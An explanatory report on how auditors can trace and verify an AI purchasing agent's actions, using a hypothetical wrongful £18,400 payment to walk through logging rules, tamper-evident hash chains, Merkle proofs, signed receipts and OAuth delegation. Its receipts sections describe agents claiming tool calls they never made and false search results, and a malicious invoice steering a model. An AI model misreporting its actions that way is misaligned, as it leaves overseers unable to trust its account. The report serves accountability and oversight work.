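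NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on the comments, identifies several practices that weaken a log. Sharing credentials with an agent creates accountability gaps, which matter most in fields such as finance that depend on non-repudiation. Running an agent under an employee's account creates a similar problem. If the purchasing agent used an employee's login, the payment system would record the employee as the payer, and the log couldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

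Human approval can also be weaker evidence than it looks. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, which undermines the accountability that approval is meant to provide. An approval record should therefore include exactly what the employee saw. It would also help to record how many other requests the employee received around the time of the £18,400 payment.

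### Records from before the session

A decision made weeks earlier, such as choosing the model or relaxing a limit, may partly explain a bad payment. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a log that covers a system's whole life, from training data to operation. One of their examples is a hypothetical bank chatbot that gives a customer unsuitable mortgage advice. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to establish which version was live, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who had approved them. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files, software tools and emails.

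In the proposed log, software records events such as the start of a training run, a new deployment or a change of settings, and people record approvals, waivers and attestations. A waiver permits an exception to a normal safeguard for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation is a formal statement, for instance that the company has a licence for its data. For each entry they make, people also record who made the decision, why, and what it covers.

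Suppose the purchasing company normally requires an employee to confirm payments above £10,000, but on 20 February a manager waived that rule until the end of March to clear a backlog. The payment record would have an empty approval reference, and the waiver would show why the runtime allowed the payment and who had accepted the risk.

Every entry has the same small set of fields, including an event ID, a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. It also has an optional signature and hashes that make later changes detectable. The deployment ID refers to a system in service, so the 64 purchasing sessions would share it. A company could add a session ID in the free-form details field or use what Ojewale and colleagues call a profile, an extension that makes extra fields compulsory for a particular sector.

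The researchers built a small open-source Python library to show that the design works. Its component for live systems logs the address of each request, hashes of the request and the response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. As with the configuration hash, these hashes help an auditor only if somebody has kept the full texts.

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not what caused them. If an engineer changed the system prompt at noon and the wrong payment followed at 14:03, the trail would not show whether the change caused the payment. The company could investigate by rerunning the recorded session many times with each version of the prompt and a dummy payment tool, then comparing how often the model chose the wrong supplier.

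### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are used for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and law enforcement. Most of the others are safety components in regulated products such as lifts. Paying company invoices isn't on the list, so the logging duties wouldn't apply to the purchasing agent even if the company operated in the EU. They would then apply to an agent that screened the company's job applications.

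Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, the article doesn't specify which fields the logs must contain.

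The EU AI Act specifies what logs must record for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers to keep logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. A provider develops a system or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. A company that built a recruitment agent for its own use could be both provider and deployer.

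The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, no company has to comply with the three articles yet.

None of the three articles requires a log to name an instance or to be signed. The rule on biometric systems comes closest to identifying a session, because it requires the log to record when each use starts and ends. But if two uses overlapped, those times wouldn't show which one produced a particular match. For other systems, a provider could argue that a log identifying only the deployment is enough for the system's purpose. That argument looks weak when one deployment makes decisions about many people at once, because the deployer couldn't trace a complaint to the session that made the decision.

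Technical standards may make the duty more specific. Smith explains that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundation, while a European standard, prEN 18229-1, links it to the Act's requirements. In June, prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

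### The privacy objection

The log that would settle the payment dispute also shows when each employee works, how quickly they answer questions and what mistakes they make. The privacy risk is much greater with a consumer chatbot, because someone may ask it about a medical symptom, a debt and a divorce in one week. If the provider files all three conversations under one user reference, the log becomes a detailed record of that person's life that a curious employee, an intruder or a court could read.

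The random user reference keeps names out of the log. The company should use a new reference for each session, so that nobody can link an employee's sessions from the references alone. It should store the table that matches references to employees in a separate system. But the text of a conversation may still reveal who wrote it.

The text can be stored separately too. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the log hold hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access rules. An investigator could then use the log to find the session that made the payment and open only that session's text. An optional addition to AU-3 in NIST's catalogue limits personal information in log entries to elements identified in a privacy risk assessment.

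An intruder can recover payment details from a plain hash by guessing, just as they could an employee's email address. Suppose a payment's arguments contain only a payee and an amount, and the intruder has both the log and the company's list of 500 suppliers. Amounts up to £100,000, counted in pence, give 10 million possibilities per supplier, or 5 billion combinations in total. A fast graphics card can compute more than 10 billion SHA-256 hashes per second, so the intruder could find the match in about half a second by trying every combination.

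Adding a secret random number to the data prevents this. For each text *m*, the runtime generates a new 128-bit number *r* and logs

*h* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*),

where ‖ means that one follows the other. The intruder now has to guess *r* as well, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At 10 billion guesses per second, trying them all for just one candidate payment would take about 10²¹ years. The company stores *r* with the text and gives both to the auditor, who recomputes *h* and compares it with the log. Storing *r* in the log itself would defeat the purpose, because the intruder could read it there.

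A keyed hash would also stop the guessing, but one key would protect many entries. If the key leaked, the intruder could test guesses against all of them. Identical payments would also produce identical hashes, so even someone without the key could see which entries matched. With a separate random number *r* for each text, the company can delete one employee's text and its *r* without affecting any other entry. The hash stays in the log, so the deletion leaves no gap in the sequence, and nobody can use the hash to test guesses about what the employee wrote.

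The company could require two people, one of them from outside the purchasing department, to approve opening a session's text. It also needs to record who accesses the records. Ojewale and colleagues propose logging each export of records as a further event, so that a later reviewer can see who inspected which evidence. This doesn't stop misuse by someone with legitimate access, but it makes it easier to discover.

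Deleting logs on a schedule limits how much a leak can expose, but a court can suspend the deletion. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's obligation to save new conversations ended that September. The order could not preserve data that OpenAI had never collected or had already erased.

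How long to keep the log depends on the kind of dispute. A six-month retention period starting on 3 March ends on 3 September, but in England a party generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. The purchasing company could keep the basic entries for six years and the conversation texts for one, and suspend deletion for any session that someone complains about. If the supplier first raised its claim after 14 months, the auditor could still identify the session, the model version and the employee, but would have the misleading invoice only if the accounts department had kept its own copy.

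## How can an auditor tell that the records are complete and unaltered?

The purchasing company writes and stores its own log, so someone there with enough access could have left an entry out from the start or changed one after the payment went wrong. An auditor can reliably detect changes if an outsider saved a small piece of evidence beforehand. Missing entries are much harder to rule out, and finding them usually takes a second record made by another organisation.

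### Linking each record to the one before

In a hash chain, each record's hash depends on every record before it. For a record with text *r*ᵢ, the runtime computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and stores *h*ᵢ next to the record. Suppose someone later edits record 12 of the disputed session, so that the payment request reads £1,840 instead of £18,400. An auditor who recomputes the chain finds this:

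| Record | Content | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | The agent looks up the supplier's account number | *h*₁₁ | H(*h*₁₀ ‖ *r*₁₁), which matches |
| 12 | The agent requests the payment (edited) | *h*₁₂ | H(*h*₁₁ ‖ *r*₁₂′), which doesn't match |
| 13 | The bank replies | *h*₁₃ | H(*h*₁₂′ ‖ *r*₁₃), which doesn't match |

Here *r*₁₂′ is the edited text and *h*₁₂′ is its hash. If the editor also replaces the stored *h*₁₂ with *h*₁₂′, record 12 passes the check but record 13 still fails. The editor therefore has to recompute every hash from record 12 to the end of the log.

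An operator who holds the whole chain can alter a record and rebuild the chain to match, because the formula contains no secret. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured about 48 microseconds to record and chain one event in their Python prototype. At that speed, rebuilding a million records would take less than a minute, and the new chain would pass every check. Signing the hashes doesn't prevent this if the operator has the signing key.

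The auditor needs a copy of a later hash that the operator can't change. If the company had sent *h*₁₃ to the bank at 14:04, the bank's 32-byte copy would no longer match the rebuilt chain.

*Agent Flight Recorder* is a design for logging agents' actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested its layers on a log of 10,000 simulated events by editing, deleting or reordering entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected every reordering, but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the last record because there was no later record to reveal them. The chain alone would not have detected any of the changes if an operator had recomputed the later hashes, which the simulated attacker did not do.

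The company also has to decide whether to keep one chain for the whole service or a separate chain for each of the 64 sessions. With separate chains, someone could delete an entire session without breaking the other 63. A single chain would reveal the deletion, but the runtime would then have to put simultaneous events from different sessions in one order.

### Checking one record without reading the rest

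An auditor with a simple chain would need every record in between to check record 12 against a hash that the bank saved at the end of March. Most of those records belong to other employees' sessions. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check the record with much less data and keeps the other records private.

The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, is left. To prove that a record is in the tree, the company supplies an inclusion proof, which contains the neighbouring hash at each level. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, print such a proof for the last entry in a log of eight. It contains three hashes, which the auditor uses as follows:

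1. Hash record 8 and combine the result with the hash of record 7.
2. Combine that result with the hash that covers records 5 and 6.
3. Combine that result with the hash that covers records 1 to 4, and compare the outcome with the root.

Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the earlier one unchanged. Suppose the auditor saved the root *R*₄ when the log had four records, and the log now has eight. The new root should be

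*R*₈ = H(*R*₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₈),

where *h*₅₋₈ covers the four new records, so the company only has to supply that one hash. If it had edited record 2 in the meantime, it couldn't find any value of *h*₅₋₈ that makes the equation work. Proofs for other sizes are slightly longer, but never need more than 21 hashes in a log of about a million records.

This design is already widely used. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, uses Merkle trees to record the certificates that authorities issue to websites, so a site's owner can discover a certificate issued to an impostor.

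The company may have to show the auditor the record itself as well as its place in the tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the full contents outside the log and encrypt each event with a different key, so the company could give the auditor the keys for three events out of a thousand without revealing the other 997.

### Witnesses against a second version of the log

An operator could also keep two versions of its log from the start. It might show the bank a tree containing the £18,400 request and the employee's lawyer a tree without it. Each tree has a valid root and valid proofs, so the bank and the lawyer would notice nothing wrong unless they compared roots. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree exposed any of ten such forks, but comparing the forked log with roots published elsewhere exposed all ten.

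Independent witnesses can make this comparison routinely. Whenever the log grows, each witness asks for a consistency proof between the last root it signed and the new one. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new root. The witness sees only hashes, so it learns nothing about the payments and doesn't vouch for their accuracy.

The number of signatures a checker requires determines how many dishonest witnesses are needed to hide a fork. If there are *n* witnesses and a root needs *q* signatures, any two accepted roots have at least 2*q* − *n* signers in common. With five witnesses, hiding a fork takes one witness who signs both versions if the threshold is three, and three such witnesses if it is four.

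### Proving when a record existed

A trusted timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time. Under RFC 3161, the company sends a hash of the record to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number and signs the result. The authority never sees the record itself. The company can cover thousands of records at once by timestamping the root of its Merkle tree.

A thief could use a stolen session key to backdate a request, but an honest timestamping authority would not backdate the timestamp to match. The auditor has to trust the authority, since a dishonest one could backdate its own signature.

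A timestamp doesn't prove that a record is the only version. The company could timestamp two different logs on the same afternoon and later produce whichever suited it, but to benefit, it would have to guess in advance which payments would lead to a dispute. Witnesses who insist on one continuous log prevent the company from keeping two versions.

The company can still rewrite anything it has recorded since the last root left its control. If it timestamps a root on the hour, it has until 15:00 to change a record made at 14:03. An operator may also delay a root on purpose, as Bindschaedler and colleagues warn, so someone needs to watch for gaps. If roots normally appeared every two minutes but none appeared between 14:02 and 17:00 on 3 March, the auditor should ask why.

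*Agent Flight Recorder* publishes its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain and no single operator controls. At one event per second and one root for every 100 events, the company would have at most 100 seconds to rewrite a record. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected these costs from 100 transactions on a test network. Actual costs will vary with fees and the price of the currency.

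Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that with a blockchain, the two sides of a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. That is an advantage between strangers, but the purchasing company and its bank already have a contract, which could name a timestamping authority or a shared log. The researchers accept that these may be cheaper and simpler for parties with an existing relationship, and they didn't test their system against either.

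Protecting the records' integrity adds little processing time or storage. The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in 100 took roughly 30 milliseconds because the software was preparing a root for publication. The researchers tested the system on simulated workloads and a replay of 38 real events from a coding agent, but not in a live service.

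### The IETF's standard for public logs

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) is the IETF's effort to standardise this kind of log for signed statements of any type. RFC 9943, which Birkholz and colleagues wrote, sets out the architecture. Registering a statement works like this:

1. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which runs the log. If the statement is large or sensitive, the issuer can sign and send only a hash of the content.
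2. The service verifies the signature and checks the statement against its registration policy. That policy is itself in the log, so an auditor can later repeat the check.
3. The service adds the statement to a log that it can extend but not edit.
4. The service returns a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Anyone who has the service's public key can check this proof offline.

SCITT calls this proof a receipt. Unlike a bank's receipt, which records what the bank received and did, it shows only that a statement is in the log.

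The purchasing company could register the root of its own log every minute and keep the proofs. It could also register each root with two services, so that both would have to cooperate to hide or replace it. Birkholz and colleagues note that transparency doesn't stop an issuer from being dishonest but does make the issuer accountable. If the company registered the root of a false log, it would be committed to that log from then on.

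RFC 9943 became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed the specification for communicating with a transparency service as approved and in the final editing queue. The IETF's steering group was due to consider one of the receipt formats on 17 December.

The standard's worked examples all come from software supply chains, although it states that the design isn't restricted to them. For AI agents, there are only proposals from individuals, none of them a working-group document. More than a dozen of the 39 related documents on the page mention agents in their titles, including one from October on receipts for agent sessions. The closest match to the purchasing case, a draft on attested agent payments, had been replaced by a two-page notice of discontinuation by the end of August.

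### Keys that change after every record

Publishing roots protects the log from an operator who changes records later. Forward integrity, which Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined in 1997, protects it from an intruder who takes over the machine and steals its current key. The logging software uses each key once, derives the next key from it and erases the old one:

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*K*ᵢ, *i* ‖ *r*ᵢ) and *K*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*K*ᵢ).

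The tag *t*ᵢ protects record *i*, and including the number *i* prevents an intruder from reordering records. Suppose an intruder breaks in during April, when the software has reached key *K*₉₀₀₀. The intruder can compute every later key, but would have to run the hash function backwards to obtain *K*₁₂. The edited payment record would therefore have no valid tag. A verifier who has kept *K*₁ safe can recompute every key and check the whole log.

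Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a method with a similar aim that requires little computation. An attacker who captures the machine can't read the earlier entries, and can't change or destroy them without detection. Neither method guarantees anything about entries made after the break-in, since the attacker then controls what the software records.

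Forward integrity depends on who holds *K*₁ and on whether any copy of an old key survives. A nightly backup of the machine's memory could preserve a key that the software has since erased. If the purchasing company keeps *K*₁, it can rewrite its own log and recompute all the tags. The bank or an outside auditor could hold *K*₁ instead, but that party could then forge entries too, as with any MAC.

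The runtime can sign each session's records with a key that it erases when the session ends. An intruder who arrives later cannot then alter those records without detection, and the method requires no shared secret. But an intruder who arrives during the session can use the key to rewrite that session's earlier records, which a key that changed with every record would prevent.

### Actions that never reached the log

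None of these methods detects an action that the runtime never recorded. If an engineer's test program sends a payment straight to the bank with the service account's token, the company's log will have no entry, no gap in its numbering and no broken hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of their recorder, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

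The company can make the log harder to bypass by giving the bank credential only to a gateway, a program that records every request before forwarding it. Neither the engineers nor the rest of the runtime could then pay anyone without leaving an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running such a gateway in a trusted execution environment, so that an outsider can check that it runs the published code. Payments made with a second credential that the company hadn't disclosed would still bypass the gateway.

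Comparing the log with someone else's records is simpler. If the bank's statement for 3 March lists 212 payments and the company's log has 211, either one payment bypassed the runtime or its log entry was lost. This works well for payments because banks keep their own careful records. It doesn't work when an agent changes a file on the company's own server, because no outsider has a record of the change.

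Three parties could supply a record of the disputed payment, and each could fail in a different way:

| Source of the record | What it could get wrong or omit | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own account | Payments it never made, or payments it fails to mention | Anyone who can influence its input, for instance with a malicious invoice |
| The runtime | Requests that bypass it | The company, or an intruder who controls the runtime |
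| The bank | Everything before the request arrived, and any action that didn't involve the bank | The bank, or someone who has stolen its signing key |

### Receipts made by the runtime

The model's own account is the weakest of these records, because a language model can describe a tool call that never took place. In Basu's NabaOS proposal, the runtime creates a receipt for every tool call to catch such errors. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, the number of results and key facts from the output. The runtime adds a message authentication code (MAC) made with a key that the model can't access. When the model replies to the user, software compares the claims in the reply with the receipts.

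If the purchasing agent told an employee that it had checked the supplier's bank details but hadn't, there would be no receipt for the check. Comparing the receipts with the agent's replies can also reveal actions that the replies left out, since those calls would still have receipts.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in four languages and put a deliberate error in 1,200 of them. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct replies and added less than 15 milliseconds per reply.

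The reported overall detection rate is 91%, but the six types of error appear equally often and their detection rates average 87%. The design is also described inconsistently. Basu says that changing the number of results would invalidate the receipt, but the printed formula for the MAC omits both that number and the extracted facts. An auditor who had the tool's full output could still check both against the output's hash. Basu acknowledges that errors in real use may be subtler than those in the test.

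The receipts stop the model from forging evidence, but not the company that runs the runtime. The company has the key, so it can create a receipt for a payment that never happened, and it can also delete a real one. Replacing the MAC with a digital signature wouldn't stop the company from signing a false receipt.

The receipts also cover only tool calls that the runtime carries out. If the purchasing agent handed a task to another company's agent, the runtime would have no receipts for that agent's steps. Basu's system then falls back on checks such as fetching the web pages that the other agent cites.

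A genuine receipt can be attached to the wrong claim. Suppose the agent told an employee that a supplier had changed its bank details and cited an invoice. The invoice might be authentic and the log might show that the agent read it, but the agent could have made the statement in a different session or before the supplier sent a corrected version. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address this by hashing together the agent's exact words, the passage they rely on, the version of the source, and the ordered events that led up to the statement.

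In tests, the combined check detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to replace one of these parts with a part from elsewhere. Checking a citation against a separate event log detected only 18% of swapped claims, or 23% when both had the same run number. Checking a stored receipt took about a millisecond, while running the agent again to confirm its steps took nearly 17 seconds.

A receipt can pass the check even when the passage doesn't support the claim. Hu and colleagues altered the structure of valid receipts 144 times, and the software rejected every altered receipt. But it accepted all 16 misleading claims that shared enough words with their source, because its basic test of support only compares words. A stricter test reduced wrongly accepted claims from 32% to 7% on 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had judged.

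The method also assumes that the software running and recording the agent can be trusted. The combined value is an ordinary hash, so a company that controlled the recorder could invent a session and compute a matching receipt. That assumption may be acceptable for an internal investigation into what the agent told an employee, but it isn't when the company itself is a party to the dispute, and the researchers don't claim that it is.

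### Receipts signed by the service that received the call

The bank is better placed to provide evidence against the company, because the company can't edit the bank's records. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt for what it received. He compares this with notaries, who are present at an event but independent of the people whose actions they record. In Sello, his version of the idea, a call works as follows:

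1. The agent presents an access token. The token includes a public encryption key that belongs to the agent's owner, and the token issuer's signature prevents anyone from replacing that key.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
3. The service encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log with outside witnesses.
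4. The owner later searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

A receipt takes up 467 bytes. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28. The timings exclude the delay in reaching a public log, because Figuera simulated the log on the same machine. The May 2026 draft is the work of one independent researcher, who says that no service has adopted the system. He concedes that services currently have no reason to adopt it, although a legal requirement or payment systems that settle only calls with a receipt could change that.

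Sello could separate the 64 purchasing sessions only if each session had its own token or the service added a session ID to the optional fields.

The log's own clock protects against backdating. Someone who stole a service's signing key could write any time in a receipt, but couldn't choose when the log accepted it. Figuera therefore uses the log's time to decide whether a receipt came before or after the service withdrew its key. This rule doesn't protect against receipts that a thief publishes between the theft and the withdrawal.

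Sello can't detect an action that involved no participating service, or a false receipt from a service cooperating with the agent's operator. Figuera suggests looking for receipts from several services, since a genuine purchase might involve a supplier database, an email provider and a bank. He also sketches a system in which certain services issue receipts at regular intervals even when the agent is idle, so a missing receipt would be a warning.

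A search of the log may also miss matching receipts. If 20 receipts match the token and the log's operator returns only ten, all ten will pass every check. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but it doesn't show whether the operator held back others. The owner could download and search the whole log, query several logs that hold the same receipts, or require the operator to sign a statement that its answer is complete. Sello's first version does none of these automatically.

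An outside auditor couldn't read the receipts without the purchasing company's help, because the company both owns and operates its agent and so would hold the only decryption key. An auditor who knew the token could see that the bank had issued a receipt and when, but not the receipt's contents. Figuera mentions also encrypting each receipt for a regulator, but he hasn't built this. In a payment dispute, the auditor could also ask the bank for its copy of the receipt.

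### What the bank's receipt would settle

Suppose the bank had signed a receipt for the disputed payment, containing a hash of the exact request, the time it arrived, the result and the bank's payment reference. A public log accepted the receipt at 14:03:20 on 3 March. The auditor compares it with the company's log:

| Company's log | Bank's receipt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A request with the same hash | Present | The runtime sent this request, and the bank received it |
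| A request with a different hash | Present | Someone altered the log, or the request changed after the runtime recorded it |
| No request | Present | The log is incomplete, or someone sent the request without using the runtime |
| A request | Absent | The request never arrived, or the bank failed to issue or produce a receipt |

In the first case, the company's log and the bank's receipt both show that somebody using the company's credentials requested £18,400. If the company had deleted its entry and rebuilt the chain, the receipt would expose the deletion. The bank couldn't later deny receiving the request, because the company would have a receipt signed by the bank.

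The receipt is weaker evidence if the company accuses the bank of inventing the request, because the bank's signature shows only what the bank claimed to have received, and the company's shared access token left no signature. The public log supports the bank's account, since it shows that the bank made its claim within seconds, long before anyone complained. The bank would also have had to invent an instruction to pay a supplier in which it had no apparent interest. If the request carried a signature made with the session's key, the bank could produce it, and the auditor wouldn't have to rely on the bank's word for what the request contained.

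Without that session signature, the receipt, like the bank's original log line, would not show which session sent the request, if any did, or whether the model or the runtime introduced the wrong payee. To find out, the auditor would have to return to the company's own entries, and could trust them only as far back as an outside copy of their hashes goes.

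## Whose instruction led to the action?

Suppose the company's log and the bank's receipt agree, and a signature made with a session key identifies which of the 64 sessions requested the £18,400 payment. The log entry also has a user field containing the employee's reference, but this shows only that the session was working for the employee, not that the employee ordered the payment. An auditor has to establish separately which instance acted, who authorised it and what caused it to act as it did. The employee may have allowed the session to pay suppliers without choosing this payee, and the payee may have come from a document the employee never opened.

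### Passing authority to an agent

Programs often receive authority from people through OAuth tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to trade one token for another and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, an agent acting for an employee receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from the employee. Under delegation, the token names both of them, so the recipient can see that the agent acted on the employee's behalf.

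Suppose the purchasing session starts a sub-agent to make the payment. Delegation would work as follows:

1. The employee logs in, and the company's authorisation server, the program that issues its tokens, gives the runtime a token for the employee. A field called "may_act" can name the session as a party allowed to act for the employee.
2. The runtime sends the server the employee's token and the session's own token. The server checks both and issues a new token that names the employee as the subject and the session as the actor.
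3. The session hands that token to the sub-agent. The runtime exchanges it, together with the sub-agent's own token, for one that works only at the bank's payment service and only for creating payments.
4. The runtime sends the final token to the bank with the sub-agent's payment request.

The final token would contain these fields, along with an expiry time:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
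  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "scope": "create-payment",
  "sub": "employee-7f3a",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent-b81e",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-session-4c20" }
  }
}
```

The "sub" claim identifies the person whose authority the agent is using. The outer "act" claim names the current actor, and each "act" claim nested inside it names the actor before that.

| Party | What it can verify | What it has to take on trust |
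|---|---|---|
| Authorisation server | That both tokens in each exchange are valid, and that its rules allow the delegation | That the employee wanted this payment |
| Sub-agent's runtime | That the server issued the token it received, for this employee and this session | That the session passed on the employee's task correctly |
| Bank | The server's signature, the permitted operation and the expiry time | The server's account of who acted for whom |

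The bank has to trust the server's version of the history because only the server signs the final token, and neither the session nor the sub-agent signs the history. Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are included for information only, and the bank must not use them to decide whether to allow the payment.

Cancelling the employee's token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens derived from it. Suppose the server issued the final token at 14:02:50, valid for one minute, and the employee withdrew permission at 14:03:00. Unless the company had built a way to pass on the cancellation, the payment at 14:03:07 would still succeed. An auditor therefore needs the server's record of each exchange and cancellation as well as the token.

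### Where the chain is lost

An agent can skip the exchange and send the bank the employee's own token. The bank's record then names only the employee, as if the employee had made the payment by hand. An exchange without an actor token has the same effect, because the server has no agent to name. The shared service account the company used in March had the opposite problem, because it identified the purchasing service but not the employee.

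The chain can also break when a task passes through several companies. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain from one exchange to the next. A second company's server could leave out the purchasing session and still follow the standard. The draft defines six ways to carry the chain, some of which show the recipient only part of it.

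*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the related problem that different kinds of token represent actors differently. The draft has separate fields for the registered application, the person who authorised the action and the actor using that authority. For the disputed payment, these would be the purchasing software, the employee and the sub-agent. Both drafts are proposals from individuals, so the bank can't assume that a customer's tokens follow either.

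Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an OAuth token can't link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. That is true of an ordinary access token. A nested "act" claim can link the two, but only if the server recorded the exchange and gave each session its own name. If the server named the actor "purchasing-agent" for all 64 sessions, the chain would be complete but wouldn't identify the instance.

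### Signed mandates as evidence of approval

A delegated token usually covers a type of operation, such as creating payments. A mandate is more specific, because it records what a person agreed to buy or pay. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025, and the published version was still 0.2 in late August 2026. According to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the initial version supports payments such as credit and debit cards, while real-time bank transfers are on the roadmap. The £18,400 transfer would therefore need a later version.

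If the employee had asked the agent to buy the same goods by card and then logged off, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would require these steps:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates containing conditions, such as the permitted goods and the maximum price. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a secure screen in an app, shows the conditions to the employee and obtains a signature. This screen must run on ordinary code with no language model, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker.
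3. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so nobody can use them without the matching private key.
4. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs it. The agent then signs "closed" versions of both mandates, which are tied to that order by its hash.
5. The merchant checks the order against the employee's conditions. The business that supplies the card credential makes a similar check on the payment.
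6. The merchant and its payment processor return receipts that refer to the closed mandates by their hashes.

If the employee is present at checkout, they approve the final order directly. Whether or not the employee is present, an auditor can later recompute the hash of the order, confirm that both mandates refer to it, and match the mandates with the receipts. The specification leaves out how long each party must keep these records and how an auditor can obtain them. It also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, so the mandates wouldn't cover the sub-agent.

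The value of the user's signature depends on who holds the key. The protocol also accepts signatures from approved agent providers, and AP2's *Flow Examples* explain that in that case the provider's key replaces the user's. The signature then shows that the provider claims the user approved the purchase. That may satisfy a merchant, but it is much weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and the provider.

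Whether a mandate stops a wrong payment also depends on its wording. If the employee approved payment to one named account, a request to pay any other account would fail the check, but if they approved "this week's invoices, up to £20,000 each", the wrong payment would pass. The agent also drafts the conditions, so if it has already misread an invoice, it could ask the employee to approve the wrong payee. The trusted surface shows the employee the actual terms, but the employee still has to notice the error.

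American Express published a similar framework on 13 October 2026. The customer approves a set of instructions, which American Express uses to limit what the agent can charge. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the framework had no live integrations. American Express plans to protect eligible customers from charges caused by agent errors, but it may reject claims where the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

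Whether an action complies with an instruction sometimes depends on what the agent has already done. If a mandate allows £20,000 of spending in a month, two merchants could each accept a £15,000 order because neither knows about the other's order. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has drafted a framework in which the parties would share a record of what the customer authorised and what has happened since. The consultation on the draft ended on 30 September.

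Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. FIDO is working on specifications for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and work from Mastercard. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says that AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while a companion specification, Verifiable Intent, standardises how that consent becomes evidence.

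### Linking an agent to a legal person

A token or mandate may contain only an account number or a random user reference. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so an injured party needs to find a human or an organisation that can answer for it. Chan, Wei and colleagues use the term identity binding for checking a person's or company's identity and then linking that identity to an agent, an instance or an action. They compare it to a number plate, which lets the authorities find a car's registered owner.

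A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and reveal the identity only when someone has a legal reason to ask, much as an internet provider may identify a customer in a criminal investigation. In the purchasing case, the bank already knows the company because it has to check who its customers are, but it needs the company's help to name the employee.

Several people may share responsibility. Chan and colleagues give the example of an employee who uses an agent, a manager who reviews its actions and the corporation that employs them both. An identity record that names only the user would leave out the manager who waived the approval rule in February. The link doesn't establish whether any of them is legally liable.

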